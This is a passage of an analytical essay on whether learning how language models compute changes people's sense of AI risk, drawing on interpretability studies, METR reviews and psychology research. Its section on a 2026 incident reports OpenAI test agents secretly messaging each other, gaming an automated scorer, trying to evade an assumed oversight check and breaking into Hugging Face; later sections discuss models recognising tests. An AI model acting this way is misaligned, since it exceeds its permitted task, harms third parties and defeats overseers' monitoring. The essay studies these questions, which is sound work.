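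Millière and Buckner compare language models with Blockhead, a program from a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. Blockhead converses perfectly because a large team has written down a good answer to every possible question in advance. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent, however well it talked. The survey respondents who pictured a chatbot as a database or a script of prewritten replies were imagining something close to Blockhead. Millière and Buckner treat Blockhead as the default hypothesis and ask whether the evidence rules it out. They grant that language models can memorise and repeat long stretches of their training data, but they conclude that the models also blend patterns into new text. Recognising the fallacy does not justify assuming that a model understands. The piano example shows that hammers and strings can make harmony,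 but evidence is still needed to establish what a particular model can do.

Scott Alexander takes a different route in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog post from February 2026. He thinks that Piper's commenters, by putting so much weight on next-token prediction, confuse several levels of explanation:

- At the outermost level is whatever designed the learner. For humans this is evolution, which favours survival and reproduction. For AI it is a company that wants to make money.
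- Next comes the main learning method. For AI this is next-token prediction. For humans, according to a theory called predictive coding, it is the brain's constant attempt to predict what the senses will report next.
- Learning produces a model of the world, because knowing that tigers pounce is a good way to predict what one is about to see.
- Underneath are the cells or the numbers that carry all this out.

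Evolution shaped the human brain by selecting for reproduction, but people don't think about reproducing when they do a sum. Similarly, Alexander argues that a model trained to predict tokens doesn't have to do a sum by calculating which digits tend to appear near each other.

His best evidence comes from a task that really is next-token prediction. Researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model needs to track how many characters are on the current line and compare that count with the line length. Using a separate internal feature for each possible count would take about a hundred features, while models can't handle such fine differences in the value of a single feature that grows with the count. The researchers found that, as a compromise, Claude represents the count as a position along a coiled curve in six dimensions and compares two counts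 by, in effect, rotating one curve against the other. Nobody designed this method, and it is far more complex than recalling that a line break often follows a certain word, though it falls well short of showing that Claude understands what a page is.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the post. Predictive coding is a theory about the brain, and Alexander calls the match close but not exact. Bender rejects the comparison altogether. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she agrees that people pick up and reuse each other's phrases, but says they do it because the phrases mean something to them and because they are trying to communicate. That is a serious reply to the claim that people are parrots too. It gives less support to the claim that models "just" predict tokens, because it assumes that models lack this understanding and intent, and the fact that they predict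 tokens doesn't show that.

Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026) argue in *Reify This* that interpretability researchers treat abstractions and statistical artifacts as if they were concrete things. On that view, the coiled curve might be a convenient way for people to summarise the numbers rather than something Claude uses. If they are right, Alexander loses his best example. His opponents would still have no evidence that models can't understand, because doubts about one method of looking inside a model don't show what is there.

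AGI Friday's July 2026 blog post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues against the related idea that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote it. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. In an example the post credits to Yudkowsky and Soares, doctors write case histories of patients with a new disease that none of them understands. The doctors see a bat farmer's cough and later his fever, and write both down, but a model has to predict the word "fever" before reading it. A weak model can guess that coughs and fevers go together. To keep improving, it has to learn something about how the disease works, which the doctors never had to do.

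This shows that the training task sets no obvious limit on a model's ability, though not that any particular model has surpassed the doctors. It also challenges the octopus argument. Bender can reply that the model has still only learned more patterns in form. But if those patterns let it identify which medicine will help the next patient, the remaining disagreement is over what to call that ability, and the name wouldn't change the effect on a patient or an enemy.

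Most of this debate concerns understanding, but the premise also mentions goals. Alexander addresses goals indirectly with an evolutionary comparison, in which a monk takes a vow of celibacy even though evolution shaped his brain for reproduction. What a training process rewards can differ from what the resulting creature pursues. If this holds for AI, the fact that a model learned by predicting text doesn't show that it will have no goals, or what any goals it has will be.

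### Does harm require understanding?

The third premise is false if read literally. Viruses, floods and faulty brakes have neither understanding nor goals, and they kill people. The harms on Bender's slides don't require the model to understand anything either.

A defender of the argument can retreat to a narrower, more plausible premise. The defender might say that ordinary accidents don't require a mind, but AI risk means that people lose control. On this view, to take control from people who are resisting, a system would have to pursue an aim through many steps, notice obstacles and get around them, which a flood doesn't do.

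But it isn't clear that the narrower premise needs understanding or goals in the sense that Bender and Harper deny. A chess program can close off an opponent's escape squares and win whether or not it wants to. Control depends on whether the system's outputs keep pushing towards some result when circumstances change. The blogger who writes AGI Friday thinks it is entirely premature to credit current AI with any degree of consciousness, and he accepts that the models learned by predicting text. He still puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at about 9%, which he considers high enough to make AI risk humanity's most urgent problem. The figure is one blogger's guess, but proving that models feel nothing would give him no reason to lower it, because he already believes that.

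### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case is a fairly direct test of the idea that a text predictor can't act.

A model that outputs only text can act if other software treats some of that text as commands. The model writes a command, the software runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This can repeat thousands of times, with the model still producing text only by scoring tokens and drawing them.

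OpenAI was running many agents at once on a set of hard cybersecurity exercises, each agent supposedly isolated from the others. Some of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI invited three outside researchers from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up work, and looked for a general way to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers, which they had already found a way to produce.

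Agents acknowledged in the reasoning they wrote as they worked that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined in anyway. They assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had reached the answer honestly, and much of their effort, including the attack, went into getting past that check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built one.

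OpenAI didn't notice for about a week. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the incident on July 16 and that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Forlini describes their behaviour as an extended form of reward hacking, in which a model trained by reinforcement learning to get high scores gets them in ways its developers never intended.

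The intrusion shows that a system that outputs tokens can act in the world. The agents may have been partly imitating the many stories about hackers in their training data, but they would still have broken into Hugging Face's servers. Piper's alternative description of an assistant, as a machine for finding the response that will earn the most approval, fits the events better than autocomplete does, because the agents were trying to score well.

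The case does not settle whether the agents understood what they read and wrote. Bender could say that the messages on the board had no more meaning to the agents than any other text, and nothing in the investigation would refute her. But the case does show that several hundred agents can work for days towards an end that nobody gave them permission to pursue, which for security purposes amounts to having a goal.

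The episode is limited evidence about AI risk. The agents were allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's customers get and lacked the safeguards of its public products, and the break-in was a long way from a catastrophe. The investigators spent six days on site, missed a small part of the activity, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The episode was also a company's failure to contain and monitor the agents, but a text predictor would not need to be contained if it could not get out.

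Some people who liked the parrot metaphor have drawn a similar conclusion. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* explains the metaphor sympathetically, as an easy way to say that the machines produce text without understanding it. But in 2026 it described "stepping back" from the metaphor for systems made of agents. It uses "stochastic flocks" instead, a term Cybernetic Forests had already been using, and cites an Anthropic executive's diagram of how Claude Code's agents work together as support. A flock can do things that no one would predict from watching one bird, whether or not the birds understand anything.

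### What the mechanics do support

Viewers can draw some conclusions from the arithmetic with reasonable confidence. The most useful is that they should expect made-up facts. The program picks a token whether or not any candidate would lead to a true sentence, and no step checks the sentence against the world. The model produces "I don't know" only if training has made that response likely enough. Post-training can make an honest answer more likely, and search tools can give the model better text to work from, but the same process produces both invented and real references, and they look the same on the screen.

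Bender overstates this point. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports her telling an audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and that one might as well consult a Magic 8 ball. But a language model's probabilities depend heavily on the question, unlike a Magic 8 ball's answers. Where the training text is plentiful and mostly right, the most likely answer is usually right too. Bender is right that nothing in the procedure guarantees a correct answer. That is a good reason to check the answers, particularly on obscure subjects, but they can still be useful.

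Other odd failures make more sense to someone who knows the steps. Millière and Buckner mention that GPT-3 handled the number 940 as a single token but split 941 into "9" and "41", which largely explains why such models struggled with multi-digit arithmetic. The random draw explains why the same question can get different answers.

A model's parameters also normally stay fixed after training, so it doesn't learn from a conversation by changing them. Newport relies on a fact like this when he describes a fixed network that cannot want, plot or plan. But the fact isn't enough to support his claim, because a model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, and software can save what it writes and show it the text again later. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used the message board as shared notes, so an agent that arrived late could read what earlier ones had found out.

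### Doubts about AI risk that don't need the word "just"

Someone can reject the three-premise argument and still think that warnings about AI are exaggerated. Piper, for example, never wants to hear the words "stochastic parrot" again, but allows that there are reasons to think AI will never develop the kind of will that could turn against humanity. The remaining sceptical arguments are about how AI systems behave and how societies respond to them.

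One is that the models are unreliable in ways that are hard to foresee. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a school problem about a boy picking kiwis, in which five of the fruit are a bit smaller than average, a detail that doesn't affect the count. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with such variations than on the originals. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that these models generalise "dramatically worse than people". If that remains true, an AI system that tried to outmanoeuvre humanity might fail because of something trivial, much as the agents in July spent days evading a check that didn't exist. This is a claim about performance, so new models can weaken or refute it. It is also only partly comforting, because the agents'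 mistake didn't keep them out of Hugging Face and was one of the reasons they went there.

Another argument is about institutions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Fortune that AI will do for cognitive work what cranes did for physical work. People still build skyscrapers, but they no longer carry the steel. The comparison depends on people remaining in charge of what gets built, not on cranes being stupid or simple. He and Sayash Kapoor also argued that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity or the internet. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) contrasts their view with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI agents soon surpass people at almost everything, and objects that AI is far less knowable than those earlier technologies. That is a better objection to Narayanan than anything about tokens, because it bears on whether people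 can supervise something they can't predict.

In the Fortune interview, Narayanan credits technology's mostly good record to people who worried about the dangers and to regulation that arrived before it was too late. He doesn't claim that AI is safe by nature, so a viewer who agrees with him has a reason to ask why OpenAI took a week to find out what its agents had done. A viewer who dismisses AI risk because the model only predicts the next word has no reason to worry or to regulate.

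## The argument that learning the mechanics shows how little is understood

Engineers understand language models in the sense that they know every operation the program performs. But for most outputs, they don't know what the numbers stand for or why they led to one word and not another. According to the opacity claim, a viewer who learns to follow the calculation will notice that this explanation is missing.

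### From the arithmetic to the gap

In the worked example about the sleeping cat, "sofa" won with a score of 2. All of that score came from the second number in the final list, because the row for "sofa" is (0, 1) and the list is (1, 2). A viewer might ask what the second number measures. Because the example is a toy, a teacher can make up an answer that explains the calculation. Suppose the first number measures how high up a place is and the second how comfortable it is. The moon is high and uncomfortable, the sofa is low and comfortable, and comfort matters more in a text about sleeping.

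GPT-3's final list has 12,288 numbers, none of them labelled. Each word's score is the sum of 12,288 products, and the numbers in the list depend on all the layers before them. The program favoured "sofa" because its sum was highest, but that doesn't explain why it was highest, and the same explanation would fit "moon" if "moon" had won. A viewer who asks what the numbers represent, and learns that nobody ever labelled them, has found what is missing from the explanation.

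Most viewers probably won't ask. Sanderson and Karpathy mention the problem only briefly, and a viewer who misses those passages may assume the rest of the model is as tidy as the example. Made-up labels could make this worse, because a viewer might think real models have them too.

At least one reader has described taking this step. *On taking AI risk seriously*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, highlights a passage from an article about AI. The passage says that "we do not understand these systems", though it acknowledges that people can give a high-level account of their basic functions. The author writes that it made them think philosophers of science should take AI risk seriously and reconsider what counts as a scientific explanation. But someone interested in scientific explanation is more likely than most people to be struck by the lack of one, so this reaction is weak evidence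 of how the typical viewer of a seven-minute video would respond.

### Why advocates expect the gap to worry people

In *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* (2023), Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety on LessWrong, argues that most people take AI for ordinary software. They assume that a programmer deliberately put in everything ChatGPT can do, or at least that experts can read the program and make precise changes to it. This implicitly assures them that "someone understands how it works and why it can't go catastrophically wrong". Ruthenis expects that learning how opaque AI is would remove that assurance and make them much more concerned, and that campaigners for regulation could build on their concern. Ruthenis proposes the message "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes".

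Ruthenis admits to having no hard data, only impressions from conversations and online discussions. The Searchlight survey has since found that more than half of its respondents thought people had written either the rules an AI system follows or its answers. But Ruthenis's prediction depends on this belief making them feel safe, which the survey doesn't show.

Some readers of the post doubted that the public has any such picture of software. A software developer commented that, for ordinary users, programs work roughly as one would naively expect but sometimes break for no apparent reason. Another reader thought that anything to do with a PC is already a black box to the average person, who would shrug at hearing that AI is one too. If these readers are right, AI's opacity will mainly surprise people who know a little about programming, because they expect somebody to have the explanation.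 Other readers had seen the reaction that Ruthenis predicts. One, who speaks about AI safety to audiences from students to politicians, had found that they grasp "we GROW AI" more easily than "black box".

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same image. In "Grown, Not Crafted", a chapter of their 2025 book, they argue that engineers understand the process that produces an AI but not the AI itself. On the book's website, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they call interpretability researchers "the biochemists of AI", who take apart a complicated system that came with no documentation. They approve of the work but think there is far too little of it. They guess that in early 2025 the field had about 0.1% as many people, and 0.01% as much funding, as the effort to make AI more capable.

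Amodei borrows the phrase that AI systems are "grown more than they are built" from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Someone growing a plant chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where it grows but not its exact shape. Amodei thinks many of AI's risks follow from this, because developers who can't read a model's mechanisms can't reliably predict whether it will do something harmful that they never intended. He also thinks this opacity weakens the case for worrying, because nobody can catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts. That leaves theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable, and he says he can sympathise with both reactions.

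People who agree that the models are opaque can still disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares want the world to stop building more powerful AI. In his essay, Amodei calls for more interpretability research, disclosure rules for AI companies, and limits on chip exports to China, which might give the research time to catch up. A viewer who becomes convinced that nobody understands the models could agree with either position.

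### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes explain how a language model reaches an answer, as they did for a simple sum. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single unit in a model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to label. So the researchers trained a stand-in for part of the model, made of 30 million "features" that each become active only in certain kinds of text. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them, then traced which features influenced which others as the model worked out an answer.

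For 36 + 59, they found two calculations running side by side:

- A rough one estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- A precise one finds the last digit. Features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. Claude has in effect memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do, but schools don't teach children to combine that table with a rough estimate.

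The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When they traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same features. They attribute the mismatch to Claude having learned to explain sums and to do them in different ways. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training data, but it learned to do them because training adjusted its parameters until the answers came out right. A viewer who asks a chatbot to explain itself may therefore get a plausible account of a calculation it didn't do.

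The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts where nobody had asked for a sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, and Claude correctly predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This partly answers the critics who think interpretability researchers mistake convenient summaries for real parts of a model. If the label were only a summary, it would be odd for the answer to change exactly as the label implies.

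Someone who checked every multiplication in Claude would have noticed none of this, because no single step in the matrix operations adds 36 to 59. Knowing that the model produces one token at a time also wouldn't reveal that it can look ahead. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the second line. They could change how that line ended by suppressing those features and adding others.

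### How far the explanations reach

These are the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even there they uncovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The stand-in model they study doesn't match the original exactly, and it doesn't explain how the original moves information between positions in the text. They don't know how Claude recognises that a citation calls for addition. They found signs of planning in about half of the poems they investigated, and they can't tell whether Claude didn't plan the others or their tools missed the planning. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a plain-language summary of the work, Anthropic writes that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do".

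Researchers have had more success explaining tiny models. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a model to add six-digit numbers and worked out the algorithms it had learned. They then copied its parameters into a larger model and trained that one mostly on subtraction. The larger model used the copied parts for both addition and subtraction. So some trained networks can be understood, but this gets harder as models grow and do more varied things. One reply under Ruthenis's post says models become hard to understand at two or three layers, while GPT-4 has about a hundred.

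Amodei said that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3% of them. He was still optimistic. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some of them making good use of interpretability tools. He said Anthropic was aiming for tools that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet that within five to ten years such tools could diagnose problems even in very advanced AI.

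In the second half of 2026, researchers still seemed a long way from that goal. *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* (SignalFire, 2026), a blog post from a venture capital firm, cites a New York Times article about researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere who were still struggling to map even small parts of their models. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outsiders who investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on the tests. A tool that could read a model's aims from its parameters would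 answer this question, but evidently nobody has one. Researchers can trace how a model reached some of its answers and can sometimes find a flaw that they know someone has planted, but they can't yet confirm that a model contains nothing harmful.

### Weather, medicines and large programs

People live comfortably with many things that nobody can explain in detail. Under Ruthenis's post, the commenter 1a3orn listed the weather, rocket exhaust, the immune system and other people's brains. No one can reduce any of these to a handful of labelled causes, yet scientists understand their general principles, and people still board planes. Control doesn't require access to every step either. An engineer who can't redirect exhaust that has already ignited can still redesign the rocket. 1a3orn argued that developers similarly control a model through its training, often quite predictably. For example,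 a language model that plays chess well will always turn out to have had a lot of chess in its training data.

Ruthenis replied that the comparison would hardly calm anyone who had thought of AI as "just software", because that person would now be hearing that a program is as chaotic as the weather and as moody as a human brain. This is a reasonable guess about how viewers would react, but it doesn't show that their alarm would be justified, which 1a3orn doubts.

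The weather comparison also has a weakness, because weather and language models are hard to predict for nearly opposite reasons. Meteorologists know what each number in a forecasting model stands for, such as the air pressure over Dublin at noon, and why differences in pressure cause wind. They can't forecast a particular day months ahead because small errors in today's measurements grow. A computer can calculate a language model's probabilities for any given prompt exactly, but nobody can say what most of the intermediate numbers stand for. A developer has to run the model to find out what it will do, and there are far too many possible prompts to run them all.

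Another commenter raised medicines, which are a closer match, and plant varieties. People develop both on purpose, often without knowing why they work. Yet it would seem misleading to say that "we have no idea" how most medicines work. The example also counts against Amodei's claim that the lack of understanding in AI is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He concedes in a footnote that people understand economies and snowflakes in principle but not in detail. A third commenter replied that the danger from a medicine is at least limited to the people who take it. The danger from an AI system that was smarter than people and resisted their control would have no such limit.

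"No idea" also understates what researchers know. A commenter with about five years in machine learning pointed out that training can finish at many different settings of the parameters, and that practitioners had long noticed, without knowing why, that most of these settings work about equally well. According to the commenter, a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory now offers an explanation, which is that many of the settings amount to the same network with its parts rearranged, so they give the same outputs. Another reader warned against mistaking progress for understanding, but agreed that "we understand very little" would be fairer. Ruthenis is more careful in the post than in its title, and grants that researchers have some guesses and hard-won insights. If a campaigner uses only the title and tells viewers that experts have no idea how AI works, viewers who then see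 the addition study have good reason to distrust the campaigner.

Large conventional programs can be opaque too. One commenter suggested that perhaps no single person fully understands the ranking algorithms of the big technology companies. But in a program that people wrote, somebody had a purpose for each line, and an engineer with enough time can trace a bad result to the lines that caused it. People do understand such a program, though their knowledge may be spread over hundreds of employees. Ranking algorithms are also an awkward example, because many of them contain trained models.

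### Opacity and danger

Opacity alone doesn't make a system dangerous. GPT-2's parameters are as unreadable to people as a current model's, but GPT-2 couldn't name the president in 1880. A system can also be dangerous without being opaque. People can explain the behaviour of programs like computer viruses, as one of Ruthenis's readers pointed out. An AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it were capable of one, it behaved harmfully, whether unprompted or on someone's instructions, and people failed to stop it. Opacity limits how confidently anyone can predict the system's behaviour.

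Tests can partly make up for this lack of understanding. Regulators approve medicines that nobody can fully explain, because trials show what they do to patients. But a medicine works the same way whether or not it is being tested, and a model may not. The evaluation group METR (2026) warned in its March review of Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4.6 that models may detect when they are being tested, which would make the results less reliable. Amodei compares looking for deception by talking to a model with asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers have some value but aren't reliable. Opacity is therefore a bigger problem with AI than with medicines, at least for models that can tell a test from real use and behave differently.

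METR's later work shows how experts judge the danger of a model they can't read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly. Based on earlier models, how it trained these ones, and its tests, it also considers them very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It lists as limitations that the models may be better at acting covertly, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

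Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk as of July was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

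The reviewers judged the risk to be low without being able to explain the models' answers, which supports 1a3orn's view that opacity alone is no cause for alarm. A model too weak to do great harm is safe whether or not anyone understands it, but that reason for calling the risk low may not last, because companies are working hard to make their models stronger. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for such research were also getting harder to measure.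 If evaluators can't measure what a model can do, they can't keep calling it safe on the grounds that it is weak.

A lesson on matrix multiplication covers none of this. Nobody can interpret the parameters of GPT-2 or of the models that METR reviewed, so a viewer who learns only that fact has not learned how the models differ.

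## How explanations change perceived risk in other subjects

Psychologists were studying how explanations change people's beliefs long before anyone tested explanations of language models. Some of their results suggest that explaining how something works calms people, others that it worries or humbles them, and others that information makes an audience more divided. Several of these results have not held up well when other researchers repeated the experiments. Few of the experiments measured perceived risk directly, and a person can find an explanation more satisfying, or become surer that the planet is warming, without feeling more or less afraid.

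### Familiar hazards and dreaded ones

People tend to see unfamiliar hazards as riskier, so a video might make AI less frightening by making it more familiar. The psychologist Paul Slovic set out the evidence in *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in Science. He and his colleagues had asked several groups, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, to rate hazards for overall risk and for qualities such as newness. The qualities fell into two clusters. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by both scientists and the people who face them. "Dread risk" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly.

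People rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. X-rays also involve radiation, but people considered them more familiar, less dreadful and less risky. Explaining how a chatbot works might move people's view of it some way towards their view of X-rays.

But dread mattered more than unfamiliarity. The students and League members rated 30 hazards, and their ratings of dread and of how likely a mishap was to be fatal predicted their risk judgments almost perfectly. A viewer could therefore find language models much less mysterious but still dread losing control of them, and so think AI risk is as serious as before.

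A new round of ratings in 1987 gave similar results, so the pattern is fairly solid. But the ratings compared different hazards and didn't test whether explaining one of them, such as a nuclear reactor, made people less worried about it. People probably got used to X-rays by having them, not by learning the physics, and they may get used to chatbots by using them, whether or not they watch a video about how they work.

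The "unknown" cluster also includes what scientists don't know. If a video explains the arithmetic and then mentions that the model is opaque, viewers may feel that they understand the model better, but also that scientists understand it less well than the viewers had assumed. Slovic's ratings don't show which effect would matter more.

### Easy articles and confident readers

Explanations that are easy to follow can make people overconfident. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment by Lisa Scharrer of the University of Münster and her colleagues. They gave 73 German participants a booklet of four scenarios in which a friend with a health problem wants to know whether a claim is true, such as that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. A real article about relevant research followed each scenario. Two articles came from publications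 for medical experts and two from the popular press, such as the tabloid Bild. The researchers hid where the articles had appeared.

Readers found both popular and technical articles credible, but agreed more with claims supported by popular ones. After reading a popular article, they were also more confident that they understood the issue and less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. Scharrer and her co-authors named this the "easiness effect" in *When science becomes too easy* (2017). They think easy texts lack the technical language that reminds readers a subject is complicated. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* quotes their suggestion that simple accounts leave readers with the impression of "a fairly complete picture".

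Real articles differ in more than difficulty, and a tabloid may have made its claims more boldly. But in an earlier experiment, Scharrer and others kept the issue the same and replaced technical terms with everyday words, and readers again agreed more with the easy version.

The effect also depends on what readers already believe. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler tested 43 undergraduates who strongly believed that people cause climate change (*Information easiness affects non-experts' evaluation of scientific claims*). Easy texts made them rely more on their own judgment, but only when the claim agreed with that belief. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that an unwelcome claim reminds readers of their limits, much as a difficult text does. The study was small and covered only one belief in one group of students.

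Sanderson's animation is about as easy as an introduction to matrix multiplication can be. If the easiness effect applies to it, someone who already thought AI was overhyped could finish the video feeling qualified to say so, without needing to hear from people who study what the parameters do. Someone who was already frightened might gain less confidence, because a picture of harmless arithmetic contradicts what they believed. But relying less on experts doesn't necessarily make viewers worry less. Experts disagree about AI risk, and an overconfident viewer can ignore Narayanan's comparison with cranes as easily as Yudkowsky's warnings.

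### The appeal of smaller parts

"It's just matrix multiplication" may satisfy people partly because matrices are smaller and more basic than a chatbot. In 2008, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues found that people rated explanations of psychological findings as better when they included irrelevant facts about the brain. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) tested whether the same thing happens in other subjects, such as when chemistry is added to an explanation in biology.

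One of their 24 examples was about male anole lizards, which bob their heads to attract females but also when another male is nearby. The good explanation was that the males bob their heads as a sign of aggression while defending their territory. The bad one was roughly that lizards often bob their heads in the mating season, which gives no reason. A randomly chosen half of the participants read versions with an extra sentence about testosterone and other hormones. Experts had confirmed that such additions explained nothing further. The final sample had 147 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and 112 undergraduates. Each rated twelve explanations from −3 (very poor) to 3 (very good).

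Explanations with the extra detail received an average rating of 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those without it. Quality mattered far more: good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, the detail raised ratings of bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99 but hardly changed ratings of good ones. In social science, people preferred explanations without the added psychology. When the researchers analysed each science separately, the preference for extra detail was clearly significant only in psychology.

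Later attempts to find a general preference of this kind have failed. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that used similar and in some cases identical materials but didn't reproduce the effect. *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), a conference poster about these tests, adds that they found no difference between politicised and other topics, or between conservatives and liberals. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists another failure, from a student project. That project may have been a poor test, because the participants' preference for good explanations over bad ones, very strong in the original study, wasn't significant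 either.

The original finding about neuroscience has stronger support. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes an analysis that pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild effect among laypeople. In the paper's own online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. The pooled effect was stronger when researchers asked how satisfied people were with an explanation than when they asked how convincing it was. Similarly, a viewer might find matrix multiplication a satisfying explanation of why a chatbot threatened somebody without changing their mind about whether chatbots are dangerous.

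Hopkins gave a good example of the underlying mistake in a press release quoted by Language Log. Everything people do changes their brains, yet headlines announce that meditation or marriage "literally changes your brain". Similarly, a chatbot uses matrix multiplication to produce both a soup recipe and a threat, so matrix multiplication alone can't explain why it made the threat.

### Finding out how little one understands

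Explaining something has a different effect from hearing it explained. In a 2002 paper, the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. The first group was only 16 graduate students, but undergraduates showed the same drop. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, perhaps because people can easily tell when they don't know one.

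Rozenblit and Keil's participants felt they understood a device less well after trying to explain it, and better again after reading an expert's account. The drop is the best reason to think that learning the mechanics of AI could humble people, but a video does the explaining for them. To get the humbling effect, a teacher would have to stop the video and ask viewers to explain why the model gave "sofa" a higher probability than "roof", and then why a real model's parameters make one word more likely than another. Viewers could answer the first question with a little arithmetic, but probably not the second, which developers mostly can't answer either.

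Hearing that experts don't understand something might also make people less sure that they understand it themselves. In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found that people rate their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when told that experts fully understand it than when told that experts don't. People seem to partly mistake experts' understanding for their own. If so, Karpathy's remark that the models are "mostly inscrutable artifacts" could lower viewers' confidence without anyone asking them to explain anything.

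It is less clear whether that would change their opinions. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people took more moderate political positions after trying to explain how the policies would work. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three failed attempts to reproduce this effect. Becoming less certain about AI could also make a viewer more worried if they had been sure it was safe, or less worried if they had been sure of catastrophe.

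### The greenhouse experiments

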